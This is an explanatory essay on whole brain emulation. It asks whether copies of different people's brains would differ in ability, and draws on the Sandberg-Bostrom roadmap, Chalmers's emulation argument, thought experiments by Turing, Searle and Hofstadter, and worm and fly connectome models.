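# Whose Brain Is Copied: Would Emulations of Different People Differ in Ability?

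## What it means to copy one particular brain

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the working structure of one particular brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, use the scan to model its neurons and their connections, and run the model on a computer, where it should behave much as the original brain would have. Popular writing often calls this uploading. Neuroscientists are interested because a working copy would let them experiment on a brain at will. Philosophers and economists have asked what such copies would be and what work they could do.

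Nobody is close to copying a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. Researchers have complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. It holds roughly 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

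Every emulation starts from a scan of one particular brain, and this report calls the person or animal whose brain is scanned the donor. People differ in how quickly they learn and in what they have learned, so if someone predicts that brain emulation will produce "human-level" machines, it is fair to ask which human they mean. This question does not depend on when the technology arrives.

### Scanning, interpreting, running

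*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew from a workshop at Oxford in May 2007, sets out the plan in three stages. In the first, technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices, which destroys it, and image each slice, most likely with an electron microscope. The workshop's consensus was that each point in the image should cover no more than 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

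Software then interprets the images. It corrects distortions, follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses, identifies each cell's type, and estimates the numbers the model needs, such as how strongly one cell affects another. The result is a very large database. In the last stage, a computer runs the model by calculating the next state of every part in the database from its present state and the signals reaching it. The model also needs a body, simulated or robotic, and surroundings to act in.

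Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that builders can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence as a whole, provided they know its parts, the connections between them and the local rules they follow. Some understanding of the whole would help the builders decide which data matter, but they would need far less than they would to design a mind. Builders who do not know which features make one brain quicker than another cannot keep the good ones and leave out the rest, so they copy the donor's brain as it is.

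The word "emulation" comes from computing, where emulating a system means reproducing its inner workings, while simulating it only requires reproducing its results. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference formally. Suppose a brain has a state $x(t)$ that changes with its input $I$ according to $x(t+1)=f(I,x(t))$, and gives an output $O(t)=g(x(t))$. A model has its own state $X(t)$ and its own functions $F$ and $G$. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if $F$ is also the same as $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

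Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

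The same goes for ability. In a brain, $f$ includes plasticity, the changes in connections through experience that learning depends on. An emulation that runs the donor's $f$ therefore learns the way the donor did and retains what the donor had already learned. A system that imitates the donor's past output well may not do either.

### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom break success into levels, which run from bare data to a continuation of the original person.

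| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D image of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A match between each object in the scan and an object in the model |
| 3 | Functional emulation | Basic brain activity of the right kind, such as deep sleep or waking |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | All the behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species |
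| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to the donor's brain than to any other, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a normal human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the donor would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the donor as a person |

They leave level 6 mostly alone because it is too poorly understood, and they do not claim that reaching levels 4 and 5 would guarantee any part of it. So they leave open even whether an emulation that behaves like a typical human could hold down a job.

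People who talk about human-level emulation without naming a donor seem to have Level 4 in mind. It requires a healthy human's full range of behaviour and learning, but not any particular person's memories. It does not fix how able the emulation would be, because the range typical of the species includes both slow and fast learners. It also does not specify how to make the emulation. A scan always comes from some individual, so a species-generic emulation would presumably be either a copy too coarse to preserve what was peculiar to its donor, or a model built from data on many brains. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a milestone of the second kind, an "organism simulation" that uses known facts about a species, but they decline to call it a true emulation because it copies no individual.

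Level 5 requires the emulation's activity to be "more similar to the activity of the original brain than any other brain", which an imperfect copy could manage as long as no other brain matched the original as closely. If the original is an animal, someone who knew it should be able to recognise the emulation. The roadmap also suggests a more useful check, which is to train an animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation keeps the trained responses.

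John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants, proposed a separate scale that ranks models by their level of detail, from grade 1 (abstract information processing) to grade 11 (quantum interactions within molecules). A grade 2 model contains only brain regions, wired using a map shared by the whole species, so it could not reflect anything specific to the donor. Grade 4 is a network of individual neurons that fire pulses across synapses of changing strength. Grade 5 adds the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane, and grade 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals inside and around the cells.

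In an informal poll, most of the workshop participants settled on grades 4 to 6 for emulation in general. Two thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need grade 8 or 9, which cover the states and positions of protein complexes. Fiala said that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least grade 4, while others said grade 5. Fiala added that it would probably take grade 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and cell chemistry contribute to the brain's computation.

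If Fiala was right, a generic human brain is not obviously easier to emulate than a particular person's. The wiring might be enough to capture what sets one person apart, while the chemistry that lets any human brain compute and adapt as well as it does might need a finer model. A copy could then be recognisable as its donor but think less well. Fiala gave this as an informal opinion in 2007, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs among the field's main open problems.

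### The argument from emulation to AI

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used emulation to argue that machines will one day match human intelligence, as the first step of a longer argument that they will far surpass it. "AI", in that paper, has an exact threshold. It means artificial intelligence "at least as intelligent as an average human". "AI+" means a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Put in slightly different words, the emulation argument runs like this:

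1. The human brain is a machine, a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long, which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban keeps people from using the capacity.

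Chalmers supports the first premise from biology, since every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense. The second premise rests on the claim that people can in principle simulate the underlying physics as closely as they like. For the third, Chalmers reasons that an emulated brain will, by definition, approximately reproduce patterns of human behaviour, and that this is enough for AI. He stipulates that behaviour alone measures intelligence, which sets aside the view of some philosophers that a machine could act intelligently without having a mind. He also assumes that some measure can rank any two systems by intelligence.

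The difficulty lies in the words "the human brain". Nobody can scan the human brain; one can only scan somebody's. Once a donor comes into the picture, an objection follows, which I is convenient to call the donor objection:

1. An emulation reproduces the workings of the brain that its builders scanned, and so behaves as that brain would.
2. Human brains differ in ability.
3. So an emulation has roughly the ability of its donor, and emulations of different donors differ as the donors do.

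If "average" means the median, half of all people fall below it by definition. An accurate emulation of one of them would reproduce human behaviour but would not count as AI in Chalmers's sense. The third premise of the emulation argument is therefore false if it is meant to cover every emulation.

This problem is easy to fix, however. Chalmers needs only one emulation that meets the threshold, so the builders can pick a donor of average ability or better. He can still conclude that some machine could be as able as some human, and even that a machine could be as able as an average human. But emulation does not by itself produce a single "human level" of ability, since a working emulation could fall anywhere in the human range.

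Choosing a more able donor also has a limit, because AI+ must be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and even a perfect copy of that person would fall just short. Running the copy faster would not help, since Chalmers does not count a gain in speed as a gain in intelligence. To get beyond AI, the argument needs methods that people can keep improving. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the editor's preface to a symposium on Chalmers's paper, lists direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution as the three he proposes, and copying a better donor is not among them.

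The first premise of the donor objection has good support among people who work on emulation. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose judging an emulation with a battery of psychological tests, with the explicit aim of matching the donor rather than scoring high. If the donor had dyslexia, they expect the emulation to have similar trouble. They allow that people might alter the model to make it more intelligent, and that a cheap emulation with too little detail could be worse off than its donor. Both possibilities weaken the link between the donor's ability and the copy's, but neither gives emulations a standard level of ability.

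The objection depends more on what "ability" means in the second premise. It can mean a particular skill that someone has learned, such as a language, a trade or chess, or it can mean the general capacity to learn and reason, which healthy humans share to differing degrees. The objection is plainly right about particular skills, since an accurate copy of someone who never learned Portuguese will not speak it on the first day. But it is a weak objection, because the copy could take lessons. It would be a serious objection about general capacity if the differences between people were large enough to matter for what an emulation could eventually do, which is an empirical question about human beings.

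### Has anyone made this objection in print?

The symposium that Awret edited filled two issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* with 26 commentaries by philosophers, AI researchers, economists and others. Chalmers's reply to all of them, *The Singularity*, sorted the commentators by what they disputed. Several objected to the emulation argument. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield doubted that software could capture neurons that constantly adapt, and the theorist Arkady Plotnitsky thought the brain's complexity might put emulation out of reach. Others challenged later steps or the whole conception of intelligence.

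Daniel Dennett and Robin Hanson came close to the question of intelligence level. Dennett said that any measure of intelligence humans devise would be too human-centred to trust, and Chalmers replied that it would still capture something people care about. Hanson pointed out that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, which makes "an average human" a moving threshold. But he was arguing that intelligence would keep growing anyway, which has nothing to do with whose brain gets copied.

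Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, complains that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little" and announces several objections. Chalmers and Awret pick out two points, neither about copying a particular brain: if the argument worked, we would probably be simulated beings already, and we are likely to be destroyed before any superintelligence arrives.

Neither Chalmers nor Awret credits anyone in the symposium with the donor objection, though one of the 26 papers could still mention it in passing. The full argument has to be assembled from several authors. Chalmers provides the threshold, Sandberg and Bostrom the idea of an individual emulation, and Linssen and Koene the expectation that a copy inherits its donor's weaknesses. Chalmers also provides part of the second premise. Replying to Selmer Bringsjord's argument from the theory of computation, he remarks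 that intelligence varies enormously among systems of the same computational type, from mice through ordinary people to Einstein.

### Could noise break the link to the donor?

The donor objection assumes that a copy can be faithful to one person. Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that randomness in the brain may prevent this.

Neurons respond a little differently each time to the same stimulus. Shores cites findings that these irregularities follow a pattern known as 1/f noise, which the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed as "wild" randomness. Coin tosses are mild by comparison, because extreme runs are very rare and one toss has no influence on the next. With wild randomness, extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve would allow, and a small disturbance can have effects at unpredictable intervals long afterwards. Copying a brain with this kind of noise is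 like copying a slot machine. If the copy gives exactly the same sequence of results as the original, the original has become predictable, which defeats its purpose. If the copy gives its own random results, it soon has a different history. Shores thinks that a copied brain, because its noise is wild, could diverge so far from the donor that it would be another person.

Sandberg and Bostrom had already conceded part of this. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until two systems no longer resemble each other, and by their strict definition nobody can simulate such a system for long. They therefore propose a looser standard, under which an emulation may depart from the donor, and from other emulations of the same donor, provided it stays "within the range of what one would expect from the original" under the same noise. In practice, the model's errors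 need to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Chalmers similarly answers Plotnitsky that an upload should do something the donor might have done, not necessarily what the donor would have done.

It seems that a copy can share its donor's abilities even if noise makes their days go differently. Two slot machines of the same make pay out in different orders but have the same odds, and a person's ability is more like the odds, because it concerns what they can generally do. The donor's brain is also exposed to the same noise. If that noise were strong enough to turn a copy into somebody else, it should be able to do the same to the donor from one week to the next.

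Shores also argues that noise may help a brain learn by pushing neurons to try out new connections, and cites work on artificial neural network circuits in which analogue noise, which varies continuously, did this much better than digital noise. If that held for brains, an emulation on a digital computer might learn less well than its donor. It is hard to know how much weight to give this evidence, since it comes from circuits rather than brains. Any such loss would presumably affect every donor's copy, so it would lower the ability of emulations in general without removing the differences between them.

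### Abilities, memories and the person

Shores's conclusion is about who the copy is, while the donor objection is about what the copy can do. These questions are easy to confuse with each other and with the question of whose memories the copy has.

Level 5 of the roadmap requires a copy to keep most of the donor's memories and abilities, but a copy could preserve one better than the other. Linssen and Koene note that automatic tracing of a fly larva's brain appears to have missed some synapses. If memories depend on synaptic connections, as neuroscientists generally suppose, similar errors in a human scan could erase some of the donor's memories from the copy, much as amnesia does. Whether the copy would also reason or learn less well is a separate question, and Linssen and Koene propose testing abilities and memory separately. They suggest puzzles for planning and problem solving, aptitude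 tests in the donor's field of expertise, and checks on whether the copy can recall specific events from the donor's life.

Personal identity and ability can each change without the other, so a copy can lack one of its donor's skills and still be the donor, if any copy can be. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the spinal cord stores some of what a person has learned about controlling the body. An emulation that used a generic cord instead might need the equivalent of months of rehabilitation before it could move properly. They do not think this would make it a different person, since people with spinal injuries remain who they were.

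The philosopher Barry Dainton's view of uploading is an example of the opposite case. According to Chalmers, Dainton holds that a person survives if software gradually takes over from the neurons without a break in the stream of consciousness, but not if technicians destroy the brain and build the model afterwards. Suppose both procedures produce exactly the same model running on the same computer. It would speak the same languages and solve the same problems at the same speed either way, but on Dainton's view it would be the donor in the first case and somebody new in the second.

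## Three thought experiments: a child, a Chinese speaker and Einstein

Long before anyone wrote a plan for scanning a brain, philosophers imagined minds running on machines and had to choose whose. Alan Turing proposed a child's mind, John Searle discussed a copy of a native Chinese speaker, and Douglas Hofstadter wrote a dialogue about a copy of Albert Einstein. *The Mind's I* (Hofstadter and Dennett, 1981), an anthology about the self, includes work by all three. Turing and Searle were arguing about whether a machine can think, and Hofstadter about where a mind is located. None of them was asking how much the choice of donor matters, but their examples are useful for that question because the three copies would start out very different.

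### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Near the end of the paper Turing estimates what it would take to program a machine to play well. He guesses that it would need no more than $10^9$ binary digits of storage, about half of what he allows for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job, provided they never had to throw anything away. (Sixty workers at that rate, with no days off, would produce about $1.1 \times 10^9$ digits.)

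Turing wanted a quicker method, so he asked how an adult mind comes to be the way it is. He named three components: the mind's initial state, say at birth; its education; and other experience that nobody would call education. He suggested that programmers could write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, instead of simulating an adult's mind directly. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If the mechanism really is small, people could program it easily. Teaching the machine should then take roughly as much work as teaching a human child.

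Turing does not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter should teach one, see how well it learns, then try another and compare. He likens this to evolution, where the structure of the machine corresponds to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He thinks it could go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

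Programmers design Turing's child machine rather than copy it from a real child, so it has no donor. But in his procedure, child machines differ in how well they learn, and the experimenter should choose among them on that basis. This difference is one of general capacity, the kind that matters most for the donor objection.

Turing also thought that people differ in this way. He compares a mind to an atomic pile, the early form of nuclear reactor. When a neutron enters a pile below the critical size, the disturbance it causes dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance can grow until it destroys the pile. Most human minds, he says, seem to be "subcritical", so that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" are supercritical, and in these a single idea may grow into a whole theory. If that is right, a copy of a randomly chosen person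 would probably be subcritical. Turing offers no data for the comparison, though, and admits that it is meant to encourage belief and is not a convincing argument.

Some of the difference may come from teaching. Turing discusses a child machine with built-in logic and points out that at every step of an argument, it could correctly apply many different rules. Choosing well among them separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both reason soundly. The machine could get its rules for choosing from a teacher or work them out from experience. So part of what looks like raw brilliance could be learned, and a copy of a slower person might be able to learn it too.

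### Scanning a child instead of an adult

Turing proposed starting with a child's mind because it would take less programming than an adult's. That reason mostly disappears if the builders scan a brain instead of writing a program. Imaging a cubic millimetre of adult cortex takes about as long as imaging a cubic millimetre of a baby's, and the adult's brain already contains decades of education. A newborn's brain has only about a third of the adult volume, which would save some imaging, but the emulated baby would then have to be raised and educated.

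Turing notes that a machine without legs or eyes could not have an ordinary schooling, and that other children would make fun of it. This doesn't worry him much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, got an education once she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. He worries more about how much a teacher can convey. If a teacher can only reward and punish, each reward or punishment conveys at most one binary digit. Filling even Turing's $10^9$ digits would then take a billion of them, or more than two for every waking second of the first twenty years. The pupil therefore needs language, or something like it, early on.

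The model would also have to be better. A human brain forms connections very quickly in its first years and then loses many of them up to early adulthood. An emulation that could only strengthen or weaken existing synapses might still be a passable adult, able to learn some new facts and habits, but a newborn emulated with the same restriction would hardly develop at all. The builders would have to model growth, including how new fibres find their targets and how hormones alter the process. If John Fiala was right that a brain's chemistry needs the finer model, an infant would be especially hard to emulate, because much of its future ability would lie in that chemistry.

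In return, the builders would get some kinds of plasticity that adults lose. Children pick up the accent of a language they hear every day, but most people who start learning it in middle age never do. The builders could also make ten copies of one infant, give each a different upbringing, and see how much the ten adults differed in ability. Turing's experimenter compares different machines, but these copies would all start in the same state.

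A scan of an adult does not allow that, because it contains all three of Turing's components mixed together. Education changes the same synapses that the initial state provided, and a map of the result does not show which features came from which. Unless builders could separate them, they could not remove a forty-year-old's schooling to recover the child that person once was. An adult donor still has a great deal of capacity to learn, however. The choice between scanning a child and an adult is therefore between a largely unused capacity and one already used in a particular way.

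A newborn is already a particular person, with its own genes and nine months of its own development, so the donor objection applies to babies as much as to adults. It is harder to address with babies, because no test given to a newborn predicts adult ability well. The roadmap's procedure also destroys the brain it copies, and no infant can consent to that.

### A native speaker in the water pipes

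For most uses of an emulation, then, an adult donor would be more convenient than a child, and adults come with skills. The most discussed example of a donor picked for a skill comes from *Minds, brains, and programs*, in which Searle (1980) argued against the claim that a computer can understand what it is talking about just by running the right program. He focused on programs developed by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story about a man who orders a hamburger, is served a burnt one and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that the man did not eat it.

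Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese symbols and English rules for matching some symbols to others. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out symbols that are good answers, though he doesn't know they are answers. He does what a computer running such a program does and still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the program doesn't give the computer understanding either.

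Researchers at Berkeley and MIT objected that the program in the room was the wrong kind. They imagined a program that simulates the neuron firings in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading such a story and answering questions about it. To deny that a machine running this program understood the story, one would seemingly have to deny that the Chinese speaker did. Searle calls this the brain simulator reply.

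Searle answers by having the man in the room operate a huge system of water pipes and valves, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When a question comes in, the man looks up which valves to turn, and the right answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the two together don't understand it either, because the man could in principle memorise the whole system and work the valves in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the simulation reproduces only the formal pattern of firings, whereas understanding depends on what a brain's physical processes cause. He does think such simulations can be useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares their value for studying the mind with the value of simulating the weather.

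The usual counter-reply is that the whole system of man, pipes and rules might understand Chinese even if the man does not, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language although no single neuron in their head does. Searle thinks it absurd to credit the system with understanding, and the disagreement has never been settled.

We can answer the question of ability without settling whether the pipes understand Chinese. Both sides accept, for the sake of argument, that the pipes give good answers in Chinese. If behaviour is the measure of intelligence, as Chalmers stipulates, the pipes can do what the speaker can do.

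The pipes' ability to answer in Chinese comes entirely from the person whose brain they copy. If the engineers had modeled the pipes on Searle's own brain, the operator would turn the valves exactly as before, but the output would be Searle's response to a page of Chinese, presumably a statement in English that he can't read it. The operator's education makes no difference in either case, because he only has to read the instructions and turn the valves.

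The reply needs a donor who knows Chinese, but not a gifted one, so hundreds of millions of people would qualify. The thought experiment uses Chinese only because Searle doesn't speak it, and a philosopher in Beijing who spoke no English could have used English instead. Nearly every healthy child who grows up among Chinese speakers learns Chinese, so knowing the language shows where the donor was raised but almost nothing about whether the donor's capacity is above or below average.

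A copy of Searle could make up the difference by studying, but only if the copy can learn, and the brain simulator reply doesn't cover learning. It describes the neuron firings that occur while someone understands a story. Taken literally, that is a recording, which could only repeat the answers the speaker gave that day. To deal with a new story, the program has to be an emulation that includes the rules by which each neuron responds to its inputs. Even then, if its synapses never changed, it could answer questions about today's story but would form no lasting memory of it. Such an emulation of a Chinese speaker would still know Chinese, but an emulation of Searle could never learn it.

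### Einstein as a book

Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" deals directly with learning, and the brain it copies is that of an exceptional person. Its characters, Achilles and the Tortoise, imagine an enormous book that records Einstein's brain, with a page for every neuron. Each page lists, in numbers, how much stimulation the neuron needs before it fires, which other neurons it connects to and how strongly it affects them.

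To ask the book a question, the reader looks up which neurons in Einstein's hearing system would respond to the sounds of the words. The reader turns to the pages for those neurons, works out which of them fire, and follows their connections to other pages, adding up the signals that arrive at each. The reader continues this way to the neurons that control the muscles of the mouth and throat. Another table converts their firing into speech sounds, which give the reader Einstein's answer without the reader needing to know any physics.

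The conversation would be slow. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each fired once a second and passed its signal to a thousand others, a low estimate, the reader would have to update 86 trillion numbers for every second of Einstein's thinking. At one number a second, that would take about 2.7 million years, though the delay would not affect how good the answer is.

The book has the same structure as Searle's water pipes, but it is made of paper and copies Einstein's brain instead of a Chinese speaker's. Hofstadter draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Searle's. He is inclined to find the mind in the process that the reader and the book carry out together, and he treats the book as a way of talking with Einstein.

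The reader has to write in the book for it to learn. Einstein's brain changed whenever he heard something worth remembering, so the dialogue adds numbers to each page that specify how to revise the other numbers after the neuron fires. Each question then changes the book slightly, and its later answers can reflect what it was told earlier. The book also stops being a record of Einstein as he was, and two readers who start with identical copies but ask different questions will end up with different Einsteins.

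If the reader skipped the revisions, much of the intelligence might survive. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, which left him hardly able to form new memories of facts or events. Two years later he still scored above average on an intelligence test. He could also improve at some manual tasks with practice, so his brain kept some plasticity, whereas a book that nobody revised would have none. The book might still produce good conversation about relativity, and might solve a new problem short enough to hold in working memory.

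Einstein's best work was not of that kind. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. He took until November 1915 to turn this into the general theory of relativity, and first had to learn a branch of geometry that his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed out in 1912. A book recorded in 1907 and never revised would contain the first idea but could not reach the theory, because it could not retain the geometry. In Turing's terms, it could not be supercritical for long, since ideas must last for others to build on them. With the revisions, the book would have whatever in Einstein's brain made those eight years productive. So whether it holds Einstein's talent or only his past seems to depend mostly on whether the numbers that determine how the other numbers change are right.

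The copy's ability also depends on when the brain was recorded. Einstein published his papers on special relativity and the quantum theory of light in 1905, at twenty-six. He died in 1955, having spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that few other physicists thought promising. A book from 1955 would contain far more physics than one from 1905, but it is hard to say whether it would be as good at finding new physics. If ageing had slowed him down, the later book would have less capacity. If the trouble was his rejection of quantum mechanics as a final theory, the difference would be one of content, and a patient reader might argue the book out of it. Perhaps the problem he chose was too hard for anyone at the time, in which case the two books might be equally able. His discoveries also depended on the state of physics in 1905, which a copy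 of his brain would not recreate. A copy of the young Einstein woken today would find those discoveries in the textbooks, and would need a new problem that was as ready to be solved.

### One life, three donors

A single life could supply all three of these donors. Suppose Einstein had been scanned days after his birth in 1879. If a family in Beijing had brought up the copy, it would have become a native speaker of Chinese, as almost any other baby's copy would. Nobody knows whether it would also have become a great physicist, because nobody knows how much of Einstein's gift was already in his newborn brain and how much developed later. A copy made from a 1905 scan would know the physics but no Chinese, and if it learned the language, it would probably always have an accent.

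The donor objection therefore matters to very different degrees in the three cases. It hardly matters for Searle's speaker, since countless other donors would do as well and the rest could learn Chinese. It may matter a great deal for Einstein, because no known course of study turns an ordinary physicist into one like him, and anatomists who have examined his preserved brain have not found a way to do it either. With the infant, nobody could tell in advance how much it mattered. Scanning the child later would give the builders a better idea of its abilities, but would leave less room for those abilities to develop in different ways.

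Choosing Einstein for even the later scan would have taken unusual foresight. In 1905 he was a junior examiner at the Swiss patent office who had failed to find a university post. The eclipse measurements of 1919 made him world famous, but by then he was forty and had already done most of the work for which anyone would want to copy him.

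## Worms and fruit flies: what a model inherits from the animal scanned

Researchers can partly check what a copy inherits from a small animal, which they can't do for imaginary cases such as Turing's child machine, Searle's Chinese speaker and Hofstadter's Einstein. They have mapped the wiring of several worms and flies, and they now run computer models built on the fly maps. Individual flies differ, so one can ask whether a model copies one particular fly or only what all flies have in common.

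### A wiring diagram of no particular worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long. Most are hermaphrodites, each with exactly 302 neurons. White, Southgate and colleagues published the first nearly complete wiring diagram of its nervous system in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986). They cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and traced the neurons through some 8,000 prints, mostly by hand. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

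White and colleagues call their reconstructed nervous system "canonical" and explain that it is a mosaic of several animals. WormAtlas' *Neuronal Wiring*, a page in the standard online reference on worm anatomy, lists which worm covered which part. One adult hermaphrodite supplied the front half of the body, including the nerve ring, the nearest thing the worm has to a brain. Others supplied the tip of the head and the tail. Nobody had reconstructed the stretch in between in a hermaphrodite, so White and colleagues used a male, because they saw no reason to expect the cells there to differ between the sexes. They used a fifth animal, a larva, only to check the nerve ring. Parts of the rear half were still missing. Two later researchers noticed that the motor neurons in the front half repeat a pattern, and they completed a model of the rear by assuming that the pattern continues.

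This method works only if each neuron in one worm has a recognisable counterpart in the next. White and colleagues found that it does. They could match cells and fibres wherever the data from two animals overlapped, but the matches were not perfect. Richard Durbin, who later revised the data, warned users not to attribute the differences between two of the worms to sex or age, because any two worms would probably differ as much by chance.

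A model based on the 1986 diagram therefore has no donor. It is close to what the roadmap calls an organism simulation, which is built from facts about a species. If such a model were bad at finding food, the weakness could not have been inherited from a particular worm, because no worm ever had that nervous system.

### Eight worms with the same genes

Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, mapped the whole brain of each of eight worms to find out how much worms vary. All were hermaphrodites from the same laboratory strain, so their genes were practically identical, and they grew up on the same bacteria at the same temperature. Three were in the first larval stage, two in the second and one in the third, and two were adults. The team counted two cells as connected if at least one chemical synapse joined them.

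The general layout was the same in all eight worms. Nearly every fibre had its adult shape and relative position by the time the worm hatched, and then grew in proportion. The number of synapses rose from about 1,300 at hatching to about 8,000 in adults. But the connections differed a good deal. About 43% of those in the adults were stable, meaning they existed in worms of every age and kept the same relative strength. Another 14% changed with age in the same way from worm to worm. The remaining 43% were variable, with no consistent trend, and some of the worms lacked them.

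The variable connections were weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each compared with 6.6 for the stable ones, and they contained only 16% of all synapses. Two worms can therefore look rather similar when compared by synapses even if they look very different when compared by connections. Witvliet and colleagues also checked that the variable connections were not mainly mistakes in spotting synapses between neighbouring fibres. Their study included only two adults, so it is better evidence that grown worms vary than of exactly how much they vary.

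Since the worms had the same genes and surroundings, most of the variation in their wiring probably comes from chance events during development. This variation may not matter much. Motor neurons, which have to drive the right muscles, varied least in their outgoing connections. Modulatory neurons varied most, but they release chemicals that spread to many cells at once, so precise connections may be less important for them. The team thinks changes in wiring probably affect behaviour, but it did not test how each worm behaved before mapping it.

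The wiring also changed with age, which bears on when to scan a donor. Adult worms had a larger share of their synapses than young worms on paths running from the senses towards the muscles, and a smaller share on paths running back. Witvliet and colleagues suggest that adults may react faster while the young may be better at learning. This is weak evidence about people, because worm brains do not go through the large-scale loss of synapses that mammal brains do.

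### From one fly's wiring to a running model

Unlike the worm mosaic, the best-known fly model has a single donor. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the connectome of one adult female fruit fly's brain. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) labelled its parts in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, counting 139,255 neurons of 8,453 types. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used a slightly earlier release, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, to build a model they could run.

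They treated every neuron as identical except for its connections. Neuron $i$ has a voltage $v_i$, and a second quantity, $g_i$, keeps track of the input it has recently received. Both follow simple equations:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T},\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt}=-\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52 millivolts, over a time $T$ of 20 milliseconds. The input itself fades faster, with $\tau$ at 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage drops back to rest. Just under two milliseconds later, $g$ jumps in every neuron it connects to. The jump from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

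$$w_{ji}=\pm\,n_{ji}\times 0.275\ \text{mV}$$

where $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ in the scan. The sign is positive if neuron $j$ excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them. To decide this, Shiu and colleagues relied on software that guesses from the microscope images which chemical a neuron releases.

The resting voltage, the threshold and the delays come from earlier experiments and models. Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, the 0.275, so that stimulating sugar-tasting neurons at 100 pulses a second would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

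Under the model's equations, one signal through one synapse raises a neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so signals through roughly 160 synapses have to arrive at about the same moment. In this model, a connection of one or two synapses, the kind that varied most among the worms, hardly matters by itself, although many of them together could.

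Without training the model on any task, Shiu and colleagues stimulated its sugar neurons, and the neuron MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the response depends on the real wiring.

They then compared the model with living flies. In one experiment they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. In the model, 11 of these types made MN9 fire, and 10 of the 11 made living flies lift the proboscis. Four of the other 95 types also made flies lift it, which the model had not predicted. The model was right for 95% of the types, but predicting no movement every time would have been right for 87%, since most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. Across all 164 predictions the team could check, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% without this experiment.

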